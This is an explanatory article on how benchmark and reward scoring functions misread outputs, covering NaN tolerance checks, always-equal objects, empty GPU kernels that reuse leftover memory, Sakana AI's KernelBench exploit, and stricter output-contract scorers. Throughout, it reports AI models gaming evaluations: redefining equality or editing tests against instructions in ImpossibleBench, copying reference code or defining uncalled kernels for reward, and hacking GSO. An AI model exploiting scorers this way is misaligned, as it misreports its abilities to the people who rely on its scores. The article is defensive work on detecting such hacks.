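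Zhu and colleagues found the opposite problem in a few other τ-bench tasks, where the scoring function searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent that outputs the entire database passes, because its reply includes the right text. These tasks make up 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks.

In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the reference answer to some questions is "N/A". A language model grades the replies to these questions, and it accepted an empty reply as correct. An empty reply may mean "no answer available", but it may also mean that the agent crashed.

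### Constant outputs

A candidate can also return the same output for every input, like the parity solver that returns a single 0. That solver gets full marks if the correct answer is 0 on every test.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function common in neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If all the test inputs are negative, the correct output is always 0, so a program that returns 0 without using its input passes. This can happen even when every reference answer is right and the comparison is exact, because the inputs never test the positive case.

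A generous tolerance has a similar effect. The startup Wafer reports that garbage output passed a check that allowed an absolute error of 0.001, although the correct values were only about 0.00006. The values were that small because they had to add up to 1 across 16,384 categories. An array of zeros would also have been within the tolerance, even though it adds up to 0.

Some scoring functions don't check the content of an output. According to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, the scoring function for FieldWorkArena, another agent benchmark, checked only that the last message came from the AI assistant. An agent could therefore score 100% by sending the same word, or any other message, on all 890 tasks.

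### A value that is never too far away

Programs that calculate decimals rarely match a reference exactly, so tests allow a small difference. A programmer can write such a test in two ways:

```
if abs(answer - expected) > 0.000001:   reject
if abs(answer - expected) <= 0.000001:  accept
```

The programmer's choice makes no difference for ordinary numbers, but it does for NaN, the special value that many programming languages use for undefined results such as the square root of a negative number. *Wrong NaN comparison*, a documentation page for the error-finding tool CodeQL, explains that NaN is not equal to any number or even to itself. Checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number also returns false.

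If a candidate returns NaN, the difference between its answer and the reference is also NaN, and checking whether that difference is greater than the tolerance or within it gives false either way. The first test rejects a candidate only if the difference is greater than the tolerance, so it gives full credit to an undefined result. The second accepts a candidate only if the difference is within the tolerance, so it doesn't accept NaN.

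Programming contests depend on tests of this kind, and many of them use a shared library called testlib. The programmer maroonrk quoted its range check in a post on the contest site Codeforces:

`return result + 1E-15 >= minv && result <= maxv + 1E-15;`

This is the safe form, because NaN can't satisfy either half of it. maroonrk complained that it had rejected a correct answer. The contestant's answer, about 332 million, differed from the reference by exactly the permitted one part in a million. The 1E-15 is meant to let such borderline answers through, but at that size, neighbouring values that the computer can store are about 0.00000006 apart, so adding 1E-15 changes nothing.

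A contestant reported the rejection. Someone whose NaN is accepted has much less reason to complain, which may be why published cases of contests accepting NaN are hard to find. The fault is a known risk in ordinary software, and the security group CERT has a rule against comparing values with NaN directly. CERT notes that tools can easily find such comparisons but can't, in general, determine whether a program handles undefined results correctly.

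The score itself can also be NaN, as with `np.mean` and the column with no rows. The Self-Taught Optimizer's seed improver would select a solver with that score if it came first in the batch. The improver picks the best solver with Python's `max`, which starts with the first score and replaces it only when it finds a greater one, and no number counts as greater than NaN. It wouldn't select a NaN-scoring solver that came later, because NaN doesn't count as greater than any number either. A check that rejects scores below 0 or above 1 wouldn't catch NaN, since both comparisons are false.

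### Objects that equal everything

In Python, a programmer can define what `==` means for a new type of object. NumPy uses this to compare arrays element by element. A candidate can use the same feature to return an object that is equal to everything. The returned value then passes a test for equality with 7 and also a test for equality with 8.

Objects that always compare equal have legitimate uses. Python's standard testing tools include one called `ANY`, for tests in which some value doesn't matter. Such an object is a problem only when the program under test supplies it.

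Some language models have written always-equal objects without being told to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In one version, they added tests that no honest program could pass together, such as one that expects f(2) to be 4 and another that expects 5. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed had broken the rules.

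OpenAI's GPT-5 passed such contradictory tests 54% of the time when repairing real software projects. A language model sorted the passing attempts by method. For GPT-5 and the older o3, redefining comparisons was one of four methods that each accounted for more than 14% of the cheating. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from redefining comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered scores on the original benchmark. Hiding them probably worked because the models no longer had information showing that an honest answer would fail. A model would still pass a hidden test if it returned an object that equals everything.

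Training doesn't necessarily favour this trick over others. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on hard programming problems, using a scoring function with three known weaknesses, one of which was that it accepted always-equal objects. The weaknesses came from earlier work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which showed that reinforcement learning can lead models that already know about such weaknesses to exploit them. In the main experiment, the models had learned about the weaknesses from documents during an earlier stage of training.

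All four learned to exploit the scoring function, but none relied mainly on always-equal objects. One mostly changed how the test software reported failures. The others mostly ended the test run early with an exit code that signalled success, the same signal that had produced false passes in the tests for GenProg. For their own checks, Hu and colleagues used a second scoring function that turned each returned value into text and compared it with the expected text. This function never used the object's definition of equality, so an always-equal object had no effect.

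Intent is easier to infer from an always-equal object than from the other outputs. A programmer can return an empty list or a NaN by mistake, but is unlikely to accidentally write an object that equals everything and return it as the answer to a maths problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "unearned" passes and confirmed reward hacking. In one example, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. The scoring function did not detect the mistake, and the paper treats this as a weakness in the scoring function, with no evidence that the agent exploited it.

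### Possible and impossible scores

Only two of the following outputs receive a score that can't be real:

| Output | What the scoring function does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| column of 20 correct predictions, 8 of them 1s | counts matches and divides by 20 | 1040% |
| column with no rows | averages the matches | NaN |
| empty list | looks for neighbours in the wrong order | pass |
| no action by the agent | checks that the records are unchanged | 38% of airline tasks |
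| array of zeros | allows an error larger than the correct values | pass |
| NaN | rejects differences above the tolerance | pass |
| always-equal object | asks whether the answer equals the reference | pass |

Most of these checks return either a pass or a fail, so their average result can't exceed 100%, even when they grade outputs incorrectly.

Large audits have also found exploits that reach perfect or near-perfect scores. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit weaknesses scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), also from Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. Most of the methods involved tampering or leaked answers rather than misread output. Still, a reader who saw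 only these scores could have mistaken them for the results of a very good agent.

In a search, a false perfect score does less damage than an impossible one if the task is easy enough for honest candidates to solve, because a correct program can at least tie with it. On hard tasks there may be no such program, and the false score wins just as a column would. It is also harder to spot in an average. If an improver produces four solvers that score 0.60 and one that gets a false 1.0, its average is

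(4 × 0.60 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.68.

With a column that scores 10.4, the average was 2.56. An increase from 0.60 to 0.68 looks like ordinary progress.

A perfect score can be suspicious if it comes too easily. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied forces too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value sometimes became zero, so the simulator calculated no strain on the plane or its pilot.

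Feldt looked for a fault because he knew the problem was hard. But a repaired sorting program is supposed to pass all its tests, so a perfect score gives no reason to check its output.

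## GPU code benchmarks and impossible speedups

Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, a ratio with no fixed maximum. A candidate that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2. An accuracy of over 1000% is always impossible, but a speedup of 100 is occasionally real, so judging whether one is plausible requires some knowledge of the task and the machine.

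The best-documented cases involve *GPU kernels*, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Faster kernels save money and electricity, but few people can write them. After Nvidia released its Hopper processors, programmers needed two years to adapt FlashAttention, an important kernel for language models. Researchers therefore want language models to write kernels, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python.

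### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Much of this work uses the 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in *KernelBench* (2025). A hundred are single operations such as matrix multiplication, a hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are complete neural networks. In each task, the model receives a working PyTorch program, called the reference, and has to write a faster replacement.

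The scoring function checks correctness first. It generates five sets of random inputs, runs both programs on each set and compares the outputs. Each task fixes the shapes of its inputs, so only the values vary. One task, for example, always multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix.

The comparison allows for small rounding differences. According to Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, KernelBench uses a PyTorch function that accepts a value x in place of the reference value y if

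|x − y| ≤ a + r × |y|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. Suppose both are 0.01. If the correct value is 2, anything from 1.97 to 2.03 passes.

Correct candidates go on to a speed test. After three warm-up runs, the scoring function times 100 runs of each program and takes the means:

speedup = reference time / candidate time.

Ouyang and colleagues summarise the results as fast_p, the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and has a speedup greater than p. In February 2025, even the best models they tested beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

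False speedups distort some summary statistics more than others. Suppose 98 of 100 kernels have a speedup of 1.2 and the other two have a false speedup of 120. The mean is about 3.6, but the median is still 1.2. Fast_1 is 100% when it should be 98%.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether five sets of inputs were enough by running 100 generated kernels on 100 sets each. The 50 kernels that had passed all five sets also passed all 100, and the 19 that had returned wrong values failed every time. This is good evidence that more random numbers of the same shape would add little. It does not rule out errors on inputs of other shapes, or a scoring function that reads the wrong memory.

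### A kernel that computes nothing

The original scoring function ran the reference first and the candidate immediately afterwards. In that order, a candidate could pass without doing any work:

1. The reference computes the correct answer and leaves it in the GPU's memory.
2. The candidate requests memory for its own output and receives a block that still contains the answer.
3. The candidate's kernel writes nothing to the block.
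4. The scoring function reads the block as the candidate's output and finds that it matches the reference.
5. The speed test begins, and the candidate finishes almost at once.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of a revised version of the benchmark, lists such empty kernels among the common forms of reward hacking. In the original version, the reference code for square matrix multiplication took 0.347 milliseconds on an H100, an Nvidia data centre GPU. If an empty kernel took 0.005 milliseconds to start and stop, its measured speedup would be about 69 times.

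The revised version uses larger tasks because kernel launch time was obscuring the differences between good and bad kernels. Its square matrix multiplication takes 3.81 milliseconds, so the same empty kernel would now have a speedup of 762. A person would more easily recognise that figure as false, but a search that selects for speedup would be even more likely to choose the kernel.

An empty kernel's output has the right shape and values. Hidden tests wouldn't expose the kernel, because the reference computes an answer for each new input and the kernel returns that answer instead of computing its own.

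*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) points out that a kernel also passed if it computed only part of the output correctly, because the reference's answer was still in memory and filled in the rest. A programmer could cause this by accident, for example by starting too few parallel threads to cover the last rows. The kernel would look correct and run faster than a complete one because it did less work.

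PyTorch's memory management makes such accidents easy. When a program releases a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block for a later request of a suitable size and doesn't erase its contents. If a reference implementation computes the values in one array and returns them in another, it can leave the answer in a released block. The example kernel in KernelBench's prompt allocates an output array filled with zeros, which would overwrite the old answer. But a kernel that fills every cell doesn't need the zeros, so skipping them is a sensible way to save time. One of the successful kernels that Baronio and colleagues print skips them.

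Their fix was to run the candidate first, before the reference has left an answer in memory. On the second set of inputs, memory may hold the reference's answer to the first set, but that answer is normally wrong for the new inputs.

### What one input shape misses

A kernel can also give wrong results only for shapes that the scoring function doesn't test. GPU kernels usually process numbers in blocks of a fixed size, often a power of two. If a row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to pad that block with values that don't affect the result.

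One of Sarkar's examples is a faulty kernel for softmax, the function that turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The padding should be minus infinity, because exp(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel pads with 0 instead, and since exp(0) is 1, each padded entry adds 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros and a block of four, the padding raises the sum from 3 to 4, so the kernel returns 1/4 for each share instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers in a block of 256 needs no padding, so the kernel returns the right answer.

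This kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen shapes. It passed all ten tests with regular shapes but failed six of ten with awkward ones. A benchmark that uses only one regular shape would therefore accept it every time.

Testing more shapes doesn't help if the tolerance is too loose. If a softmax kernel padded a row of 1,025 zeros to 2,048 entries with more zeros and counted the padding, each output would be about 0.0005 instead of 0.0010, and an absolute tolerance of 0.01 would let that pass.

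Sarkar wrote nine faulty kernels, based on mistakes that language models are known to make, and 15 correct ones. The test drew shapes from lists that deliberately included awkward sizes, and compared the outputs with a high-precision calculation. It rejected every faulty kernel and accepted every correct one. With one more pair of kernels added, the test gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

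The softmax result is convincing, but some of the others are less so. Six of the nine bugs don't depend much on shape. One omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a function common in language models, which doubles every output, so an input of 1 returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84. Sarkar attributes the success of such kernels on ordinary benchmarks to loose tolerances but doesn't give the tolerance, and one of 0.01 would have caught this error. Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment also can't show how often models produce them.

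Some evidence comes from kernels that models wrote themselves. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports the share of test shapes on which six models' kernels passed. The average was 100% for the nine easiest operations, 45% for attention (a central operation in language models), and 22% for the hardest operation. These averages don't separate kernels that fail only at certain shapes from kernels that fail at every shape.

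KernelBench fixes the shapes by design. The fastest kernel for an operation depends on the size of the data, and a company that always uses one size may want a kernel for that size only. By that standard, a specialised kernel is a legitimate answer, unless it is presented as a general replacement for the PyTorch operation.

A candidate program may also raise its score by changing the shape of the data it processes. CUDA-L1, a 2025 paper on using reinforcement learning to speed up CUDA code, reports that its system learned to shrink the problem's dimensions, such as the number of examples processed at once. Halving the side of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them by a factor of eight, so the result looks like a large speedup. The trick works only if the candidate's code can influence the size of the inputs, and it fails if the scoring function sets the sizes itself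 and checks that the output has the full shape.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that searched for fast kernels on all 250 KernelBench tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the range the company announced. The project page for Lange, Prasad and colleagues' *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) listed higher speedups, of up to 381× for instance normalisation, which rescales the data in a neural network, and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices, in which every number above the diagonal is 0.

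The median speedup was much smaller, at 1.34x across all 250 tasks and 1.52x on the 186 where the system matched or beat PyTorch.

Outsiders began testing the released kernels, and a Twitter user called main_horse helped show that some of their scores were invalid. Within days the company admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check. The statement doesn't give details, but the exploit was probably the reuse of old answers described above. In his newsletter *Import AI* (2025), Jack Clark compared it to a system marking its own homework.

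The company first said that this had happened "in a number of cases". In the amended report, Lange and colleagues write "in a small percentage of cases" and add that they have made the scoring code more robust. They still give the median as 1.52. That is plausible even if some of the largest results were false, because a few extreme values hardly change a median.

The search method could have spread the exploit. In each round, the system gave its language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, so the models could learn what made the faster ones better. An empty kernel that passed would have come last, as the fastest example and the one to follow. The system also archived successful kernels and could retrieve them as examples for related tasks.

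Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark more closely in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49.

They excluded over 40% of the tasks, most of them because the PyTorch reference did unnecessary work. One such task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is 0 everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference performs a full matrix multiplication, while a good kernel just scales each row. The follow-up's kernel for this task had a speedup of 51, and Ouyang and colleagues had reported 13 for a similar one. These kernels really are faster, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is not due to cheating alone.

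Another excluded task also had a shape-related mistake. It averages values along one dimension, leaving a single number there, and later applies softmax along the same dimension. The softmax of a single number is exp(x)/exp(x), which is always 1. The winning kernel wrote 1.0 into the output and had a speedup of 123.6. Its output was correct for every input, so no correctness test could have rejected it, even with new shapes and a tolerance of zero.

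In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired tasks of this kind by moving operations that cancelled each other out and fixing some loss functions that had extra dimensions because of broadcasting. METR had earlier removed 43 tasks for similar reasons, including some whose outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer.

### Rewards and checks in training

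When developers train a model on kernel tasks, the speedup becomes part of the reward, and false speedups can shape the model itself. Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin to write CUDA kernels and to revise them over several turns. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

reward = 0.3 + speedup.

In early experiments, smaller models often copied the PyTorch reference. Some wrote a broken kernel with a fallback that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed. Others defined their program as an extension of the reference, so the reference code did the computation. A copy runs at the speed of the original and earns a reward of 1.3, while a genuine kernel that runs at half that speed earns 0.8. A model that can't yet write good kernels therefore earns the most by copying.

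The team switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, and gave no reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made functions or contained the code needed for the other two tricks. They also enlarged some tasks and ran the candidate before the reference. After training, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel in 16 attempts rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup of the best attempts rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The average speedup over all attempts, counting incorrect ones as 0, rose from 0.08 to 0.40. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

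Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, did measure the effect of a check. Their models wrote Triton kernels, and the basic reward for a correct one was

reward = 1 + min(speedup, 3).

The limit of 3 keeps a timing error from producing an enormous reward. It doesn't stop a false result from beating an honest one, as these examples show:

| Candidate, if nothing else intervenes | Kevin's reward | Dr. Kernel's basic reward |
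|---|---|---|
| incorrect kernel | 0 | 0 |
| correct kernel at half of PyTorch's speed | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| copy of the PyTorch reference | 1.3 | 2 |
| correct kernel at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| empty kernel that returns the old answer, with a speedup of 69 | 69.3 | 4 |

An earlier model, AutoTriton, received a reward only if its code contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Some of its programs satisfied this rule by defining a kernel but never calling it. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of its output on single-operation tasks. Their own check records which kernels run and counts a program as incorrect if none do.

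Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, a version using standard GRPO kept improving until about step 200, and the team's modified method did better still. All versions faced the same strict evaluation, so the comparison is fair and suggests that hacks displace real learning as well as inflating the score.

The check confirms that a kernel ran, but not that it produced the output, so a program that calls an empty kernel would pass. Catching that case still depends on the order in which the scoring function runs the two programs, or on some other protection against the reuse of old memory.

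Liu and colleagues call another problem lazy optimisation. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a trivial addition and left everything else to PyTorch, so its kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU's running time, compared with 86% in a better solution to the same kind of problem. Liu and colleagues therefore added this share to the reward, which encouraged the model to work on the slow parts. The share doesn't reveal an empty kernel, because if nothing else runs on the GPU, the empty kernel accounts for all of the running time.

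*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* uses a similar measure to test newer models. It asks for kernels in a specialised language called FlyDSL and counts how many operations spend more than half their GPU time in FlyDSL code:

| Model | Fully correct operations | Operations running mostly in FlyDSL |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 6 |
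| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 26 |

The first three models relied on existing library code for roughly half or more of their correct answers. Opus 4.7 wrote real FlyDSL kernels even for some operations it didn't get fully right. A ranking by correctness alone would put Opus 4.7 almost level with Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max.

These problems extend beyond GPU kernels. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe a growing number of hacks on GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make existing software faster. Some agents failed to speed up the code and instead exploited the evaluation software or tuned their work to the tests. ImpossibleBench had provoked such behaviour with contradictory tests, but Shetty and Jain found that realistic tasks also provoked it when they were hard.

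### Testing a speedup against the hardware

A kernel can't move data faster than the GPU's memory allows or calculate faster than its processors allow. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends working out the minimum time for each and treating the larger one as the lower limit on the kernel's runtime. A kernel that finishes sooner can't have done all the work.

Take ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and apply it to a billion numbers of 4 bytes each. The kernel must read 4 billion bytes and write 4 billion. An H100 can move at most about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its main memory, so the minimum time is

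(8 × 10⁹ bytes) / (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 2.4 milliseconds.

The arithmetic takes far less time than memory access, so memory sets the limit. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds and memory access takes at least 2.4, no correct kernel can have a speedup above 3 / 2.4 = 1.25. A claimed speedup of 2 would be false, although it looks ordinary.

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. In a 2-byte number format, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

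Similar reasoning casts doubt on Sakana's largest figures even without the original timings. In a product of two lower triangular matrices, about five sixths of the multiplications involve a zero. Skipping them all reduces the arithmetic by a factor of six at most. For a speedup of 147 times, PyTorch would have had to run at about 4% of the new kernel's efficiency, unless the kernel switched to a less precise number format that the hardware processes faster. In a later experiment in the amended report, the best speedup on this task was about 4.5 times.

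Instance normalisation has to read every number and write every result at least once, which takes some minimum time. A kernel could be 381 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least 381 times that minimum, which is hard to believe of a widely used library working on a large array.

The calculation must reflect what the task requires, not how the reference implementation does it. If one of the two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices is diagonal, a good kernel only has to read the other matrix and write the result, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Applying the limit for a full multiplication, 0.138 milliseconds, would wrongly reject a valid kernel. Small arrays can also cause false alarms, because a GPU may keep them in its fast internal memory between runs and avoid most of the traffic to main memory.

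A false speedup can also be physically possible, so that only a better correctness test would expose it. For example, if a kernel processes 90% of the billion numbers at PyTorch's usual pace and values left in memory supply the rest, it takes 2.7 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.11. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab advises inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even if it has passed every automated check.

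*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the hardware's limits to guide agents' search and adds a separate review for kernels that game the benchmark. To compare its results with Sakana's, it took the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana's archive for each of 59 tasks. If the review found that a kernel gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, it was replaced by the next fastest, until one was acceptable or none remained.

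Researchers have not yet settled on a method for checking claims about speed. *KernelBenchX* (2026), which tests generated kernels on 176 tasks and six GPUs, calls the validity of performance results "a distinct and unsolved challenge".

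## Writing a scoring function that rejects the wrong output

A scoring function can avoid most misreadings by checking the form of a candidate's output before comparing it with anything. The check needs an *output contract*, an explicit statement of the type, shape, length and range that the output must have. For each puzzle in the parity task, the contract requires a flat list of 20 whole numbers, each 0 or 1, in the same order as the test strings.

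### A parity scorer that checks its input

A short function can enforce this contract. It takes the solver's raw output and the number of test strings, n, and either returns a clean list or raises an error:

```
import numpy as np

def read_labels(raw, n):
    labels = np.array(raw)
    if labels.dtype.kind not in "biu":
        raise ValueError(f"expected whole numbers, got {labels.dtype}")
    if labels.shape != (n,):
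        raise ValueError(f"expected shape ({n},), got {labels.shape}")
    if not ((labels == 0) | (labels == 1)).all():
        raise ValueError("expected only 0s and 1s")
    return labels.tolist()
```

`np.array` copies the output into a new array. By default the copy is a plain NumPy array, even if the solver returned an array subclass with its own definition of `==`. The type check accepts only b, i and u, NumPy's codes for booleans, signed integers and unsigned integers. It rejects everything else, including text, floating-point numbers (NaN among them) and always-equal objects.

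The shape check covers both the number of dimensions and the length. A column of 20 fails with the message "expected shape (20,), got (20, 1)", which gives a programmer enough information to fix the solver. The shape check also rejects an empty array, which the check for permitted values would accept because `all()` returns true on empty input. Finally, `tolist` turns the array into an ordinary Python list.

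A second function runs the solver on each puzzle and does the scoring:

```
def score_solver(solver, puzzles):
    scores = []
    for train_x, train_y, test_x, truth in puzzles:
        n = len(truth)
        try:
            labels = read_labels(solver(train_x, train_y, test_x), n)
        except Exception as error:
            print("Solver failed:", error)
            scores.append(0.0)
            continue
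        matches = sum(p == t for p, t in zip(labels, truth))
        score = matches / n
        if not 0 <= score <= 1:
            raise RuntimeError(f"impossible accuracy: {score}")
        scores.append(score)
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

`zip` pairs each prediction with the label at the same position. Unlike NumPy's `==`, it never broadcasts one list to match the other's shape. It is slower, but the difference is negligible with 20 labels. The range check stops the program unless the score lies between 0 and 1, so it also catches NaN.

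In the version above, the exception handler covers only running the solver and reading its output. A solver that breaks the contract gets 0 and a logged reason, while an impossible accuracy stops the run. The function that Zelikman and colleagues printed also puts the comparison inside the handler, which catches every kind of error. If someone added a range check there, the handler would catch the check's own error, record a 0 and let the search continue.

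The range check should never fire in the current code, because 20 pairs can't produce more than 20 matches. It is there in case somebody later replaces the loop with a faster line of NumPy, or changes the puzzle generator so that it produces labels in a different shape.

The example leaves out time limits and the sandbox. In real use, the solver should run in a separate process that sends back only data, because a program that shares a process with the scoring function can alter NumPy.

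### Comparing the repairs

Zelikman and colleagues flattened the output instead of rejecting it. Other programmers might average the comparisons with `np.mean`, or clip the score with `min(score, 1)`. The table below applies each repair to the same 20 labels as before, eight of them 1s. "Error" means that NumPy could not compare the arrays, so the exception handler returned a score of 0.

| Output | Original line | Flatten | Mean | Clip at 1 | Reject |
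|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat list, all correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| flat list, 19 correct | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| column, all correct | 1040% | 100% | 52% | 100% | rejected |
| column of zeros | 1200% | 60% | 60% | 100% | rejected |
| single row, all correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | rejected |
| a single 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | rejected |
| a row of 0s above a row of 1s | 100% | error | 50% | 100% | rejected |
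| two columns of ten, all correct | error | about 55% | error | error | rejected |

Clipping is the worst of the four repairs. It gives a column of zeros a perfect score, which beats a legitimate solution with 19 correct labels and ties with one that has all 20. Python's `max` returns the first tied candidate, so the column wins that tie if it comes earlier in the batch. Clipping also removes the number that somebody noticed in the original line's output.

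Taking the mean also removes the warning, but it errs in the other direction by scoring good solvers too low. A perfect solver that returns a column scores about the same as one that guesses at random.

Flattening correctly scores the two columns that prompted it, but it still accepts a single 0 as 20 predictions. It also introduces a fault. Suppose a solver processes the strings in two batches of ten and stores each batch's predictions as a column. The original line raises an error because NumPy can't compare a 10 by 2 array with a list of 20. Flattening reads the array row by row, which puts the 1st prediction first, the 11th second, the 2nd third and so on. Only the first and last predictions line up with their own labels. The rest match about half the time, so a perfect solver scores about 55%.

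Checking the length after flattening would reject the single 0 but not the two columns, because a 10 by 2 array contains 20 numbers.

Rejection gives the right result for every output that could earn a solver an undeserved score. Its drawback appears in the two rows of the table where a solver scored zero despite getting every label right and returning them in an unambiguous order.

A compromise is to accept a few harmless formats by name and reject all others. Two extra lines before the shape check are enough:

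```
    if labels.shape in [(n, 1), (1, n)]:
        labels = labels.reshape(n)
```

The columns and the single row now get their proper scores, and everything below them in the table still fails. This works because a single row or column has only one sensible reading order.

### Strict and tolerant scorers

How much a scorer should tolerate depends partly on what it is meant to measure. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. It uses the term "clerical difficulty" for tasks that are hard only because the required output is convoluted. For example, an agent may fail because it put a dollar sign in a field that should contain a bare number. That is a real mistake, but a system administration benchmark should measure skill at administering systems rather than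 at formatting output.

Unstated requirements make this worse. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a mathematics dataset that assumes every answer will begin with "Answer:", and cite an analysis in which hidden assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

Every extra format that a scorer accepts is another way for it to misread an answer. The mathematics library that the Reflection Team started from accepted wrong answers because it tried to convert many kinds of expression. A lenient check on word problems gave credit when the right number appeared anywhere in the working. A strict contract is also much easier to test because it allows only one valid form.

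The harm done by strict scoring depends on how people use the score. In a program search, rejecting a good candidate usually does little harm, and far less than keeping a false one. If one good solver in ten returns a column and a batch contains three good solvers, the chance of losing all three is about one in a thousand, assuming they make the mistake independently.

A strict format may do little harm to training after the early steps, as long as the model sometimes gets the format right at the start. The small model rewarded for tags alone learned to use them within 20 steps, but its accuracy collapsed, so the reward for correct answers has to outweigh the reward for format.

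Rejecting output of the wrong shape does more harm in a benchmark that compares models. Suppose that a model solves 80% of the puzzles but returns a column for a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty. A strict scorer gives it 60%, and a reader will probably conclude that it is bad at parity. It would be more informative to report that 75% of its outputs met the contract and that 80% of those were correct. A search or a training run shouldn't maximise the second figure, though, because a candidate could raise it by returning the wrong shape on every puzzle it found hard.

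Stating the required output format in the task removes much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend this, and treat a failure to follow a stated format as a true failure. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the natural place to state the format is the utility description, because GPT-4 tended to drop instructions that the team put in the seed improver's prompt.

Bercovich would keep such instructions short, because each additional word can introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests miss. Bercovich also thinks an agent doesn't need to know how the tests work, but following the instructions should be enough to pass the tests. The one-sentence contract for the parity task satisfies both pieces of advice. Passing the error message back to the model would help too, because the model can't tell from a score of 0 alone that its predictions were in a column.

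### What to do with an impossible score

A solver that returns a column has broken the contract, so 0 is a fair score for it. An accuracy of 1040% proves only that the scoring function is wrong, since the solver may have labelled every string correctly.

Recording an impossible score as 0 lets the search continue, but with a scoring function now known to be faulty. Recording it as the maximum has the same drawback and also rewards the candidate.

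The better response is to stop and save the candidate's code, its raw output, the correct labels, the random seed and the library versions, so that someone can repeat the comparison by hand on one puzzle. Once they have found the fault, the output that exposed it should become a permanent test of the scorer, and every candidate that the old version scored needs to be scored again.

If stopping an overnight search over one bad number seems excessive, the search can continue until a person is available, provided that everyone treats the results from that period as provisional. It should set the candidate aside without a score and not rank it against the others.

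The check should cover each puzzle's score as well as the average, because the average can stay below 1 when only a few outputs are columns. Some scores have no single limit to check against. For GPU kernels, the maximum depends on the speed of the hardware and differs from task to task.

A range check tests only the score, so it can't distinguish a solver that earned 60% from one that returned a single 0, or a perfect solver from one that returned a pair of constant rows.

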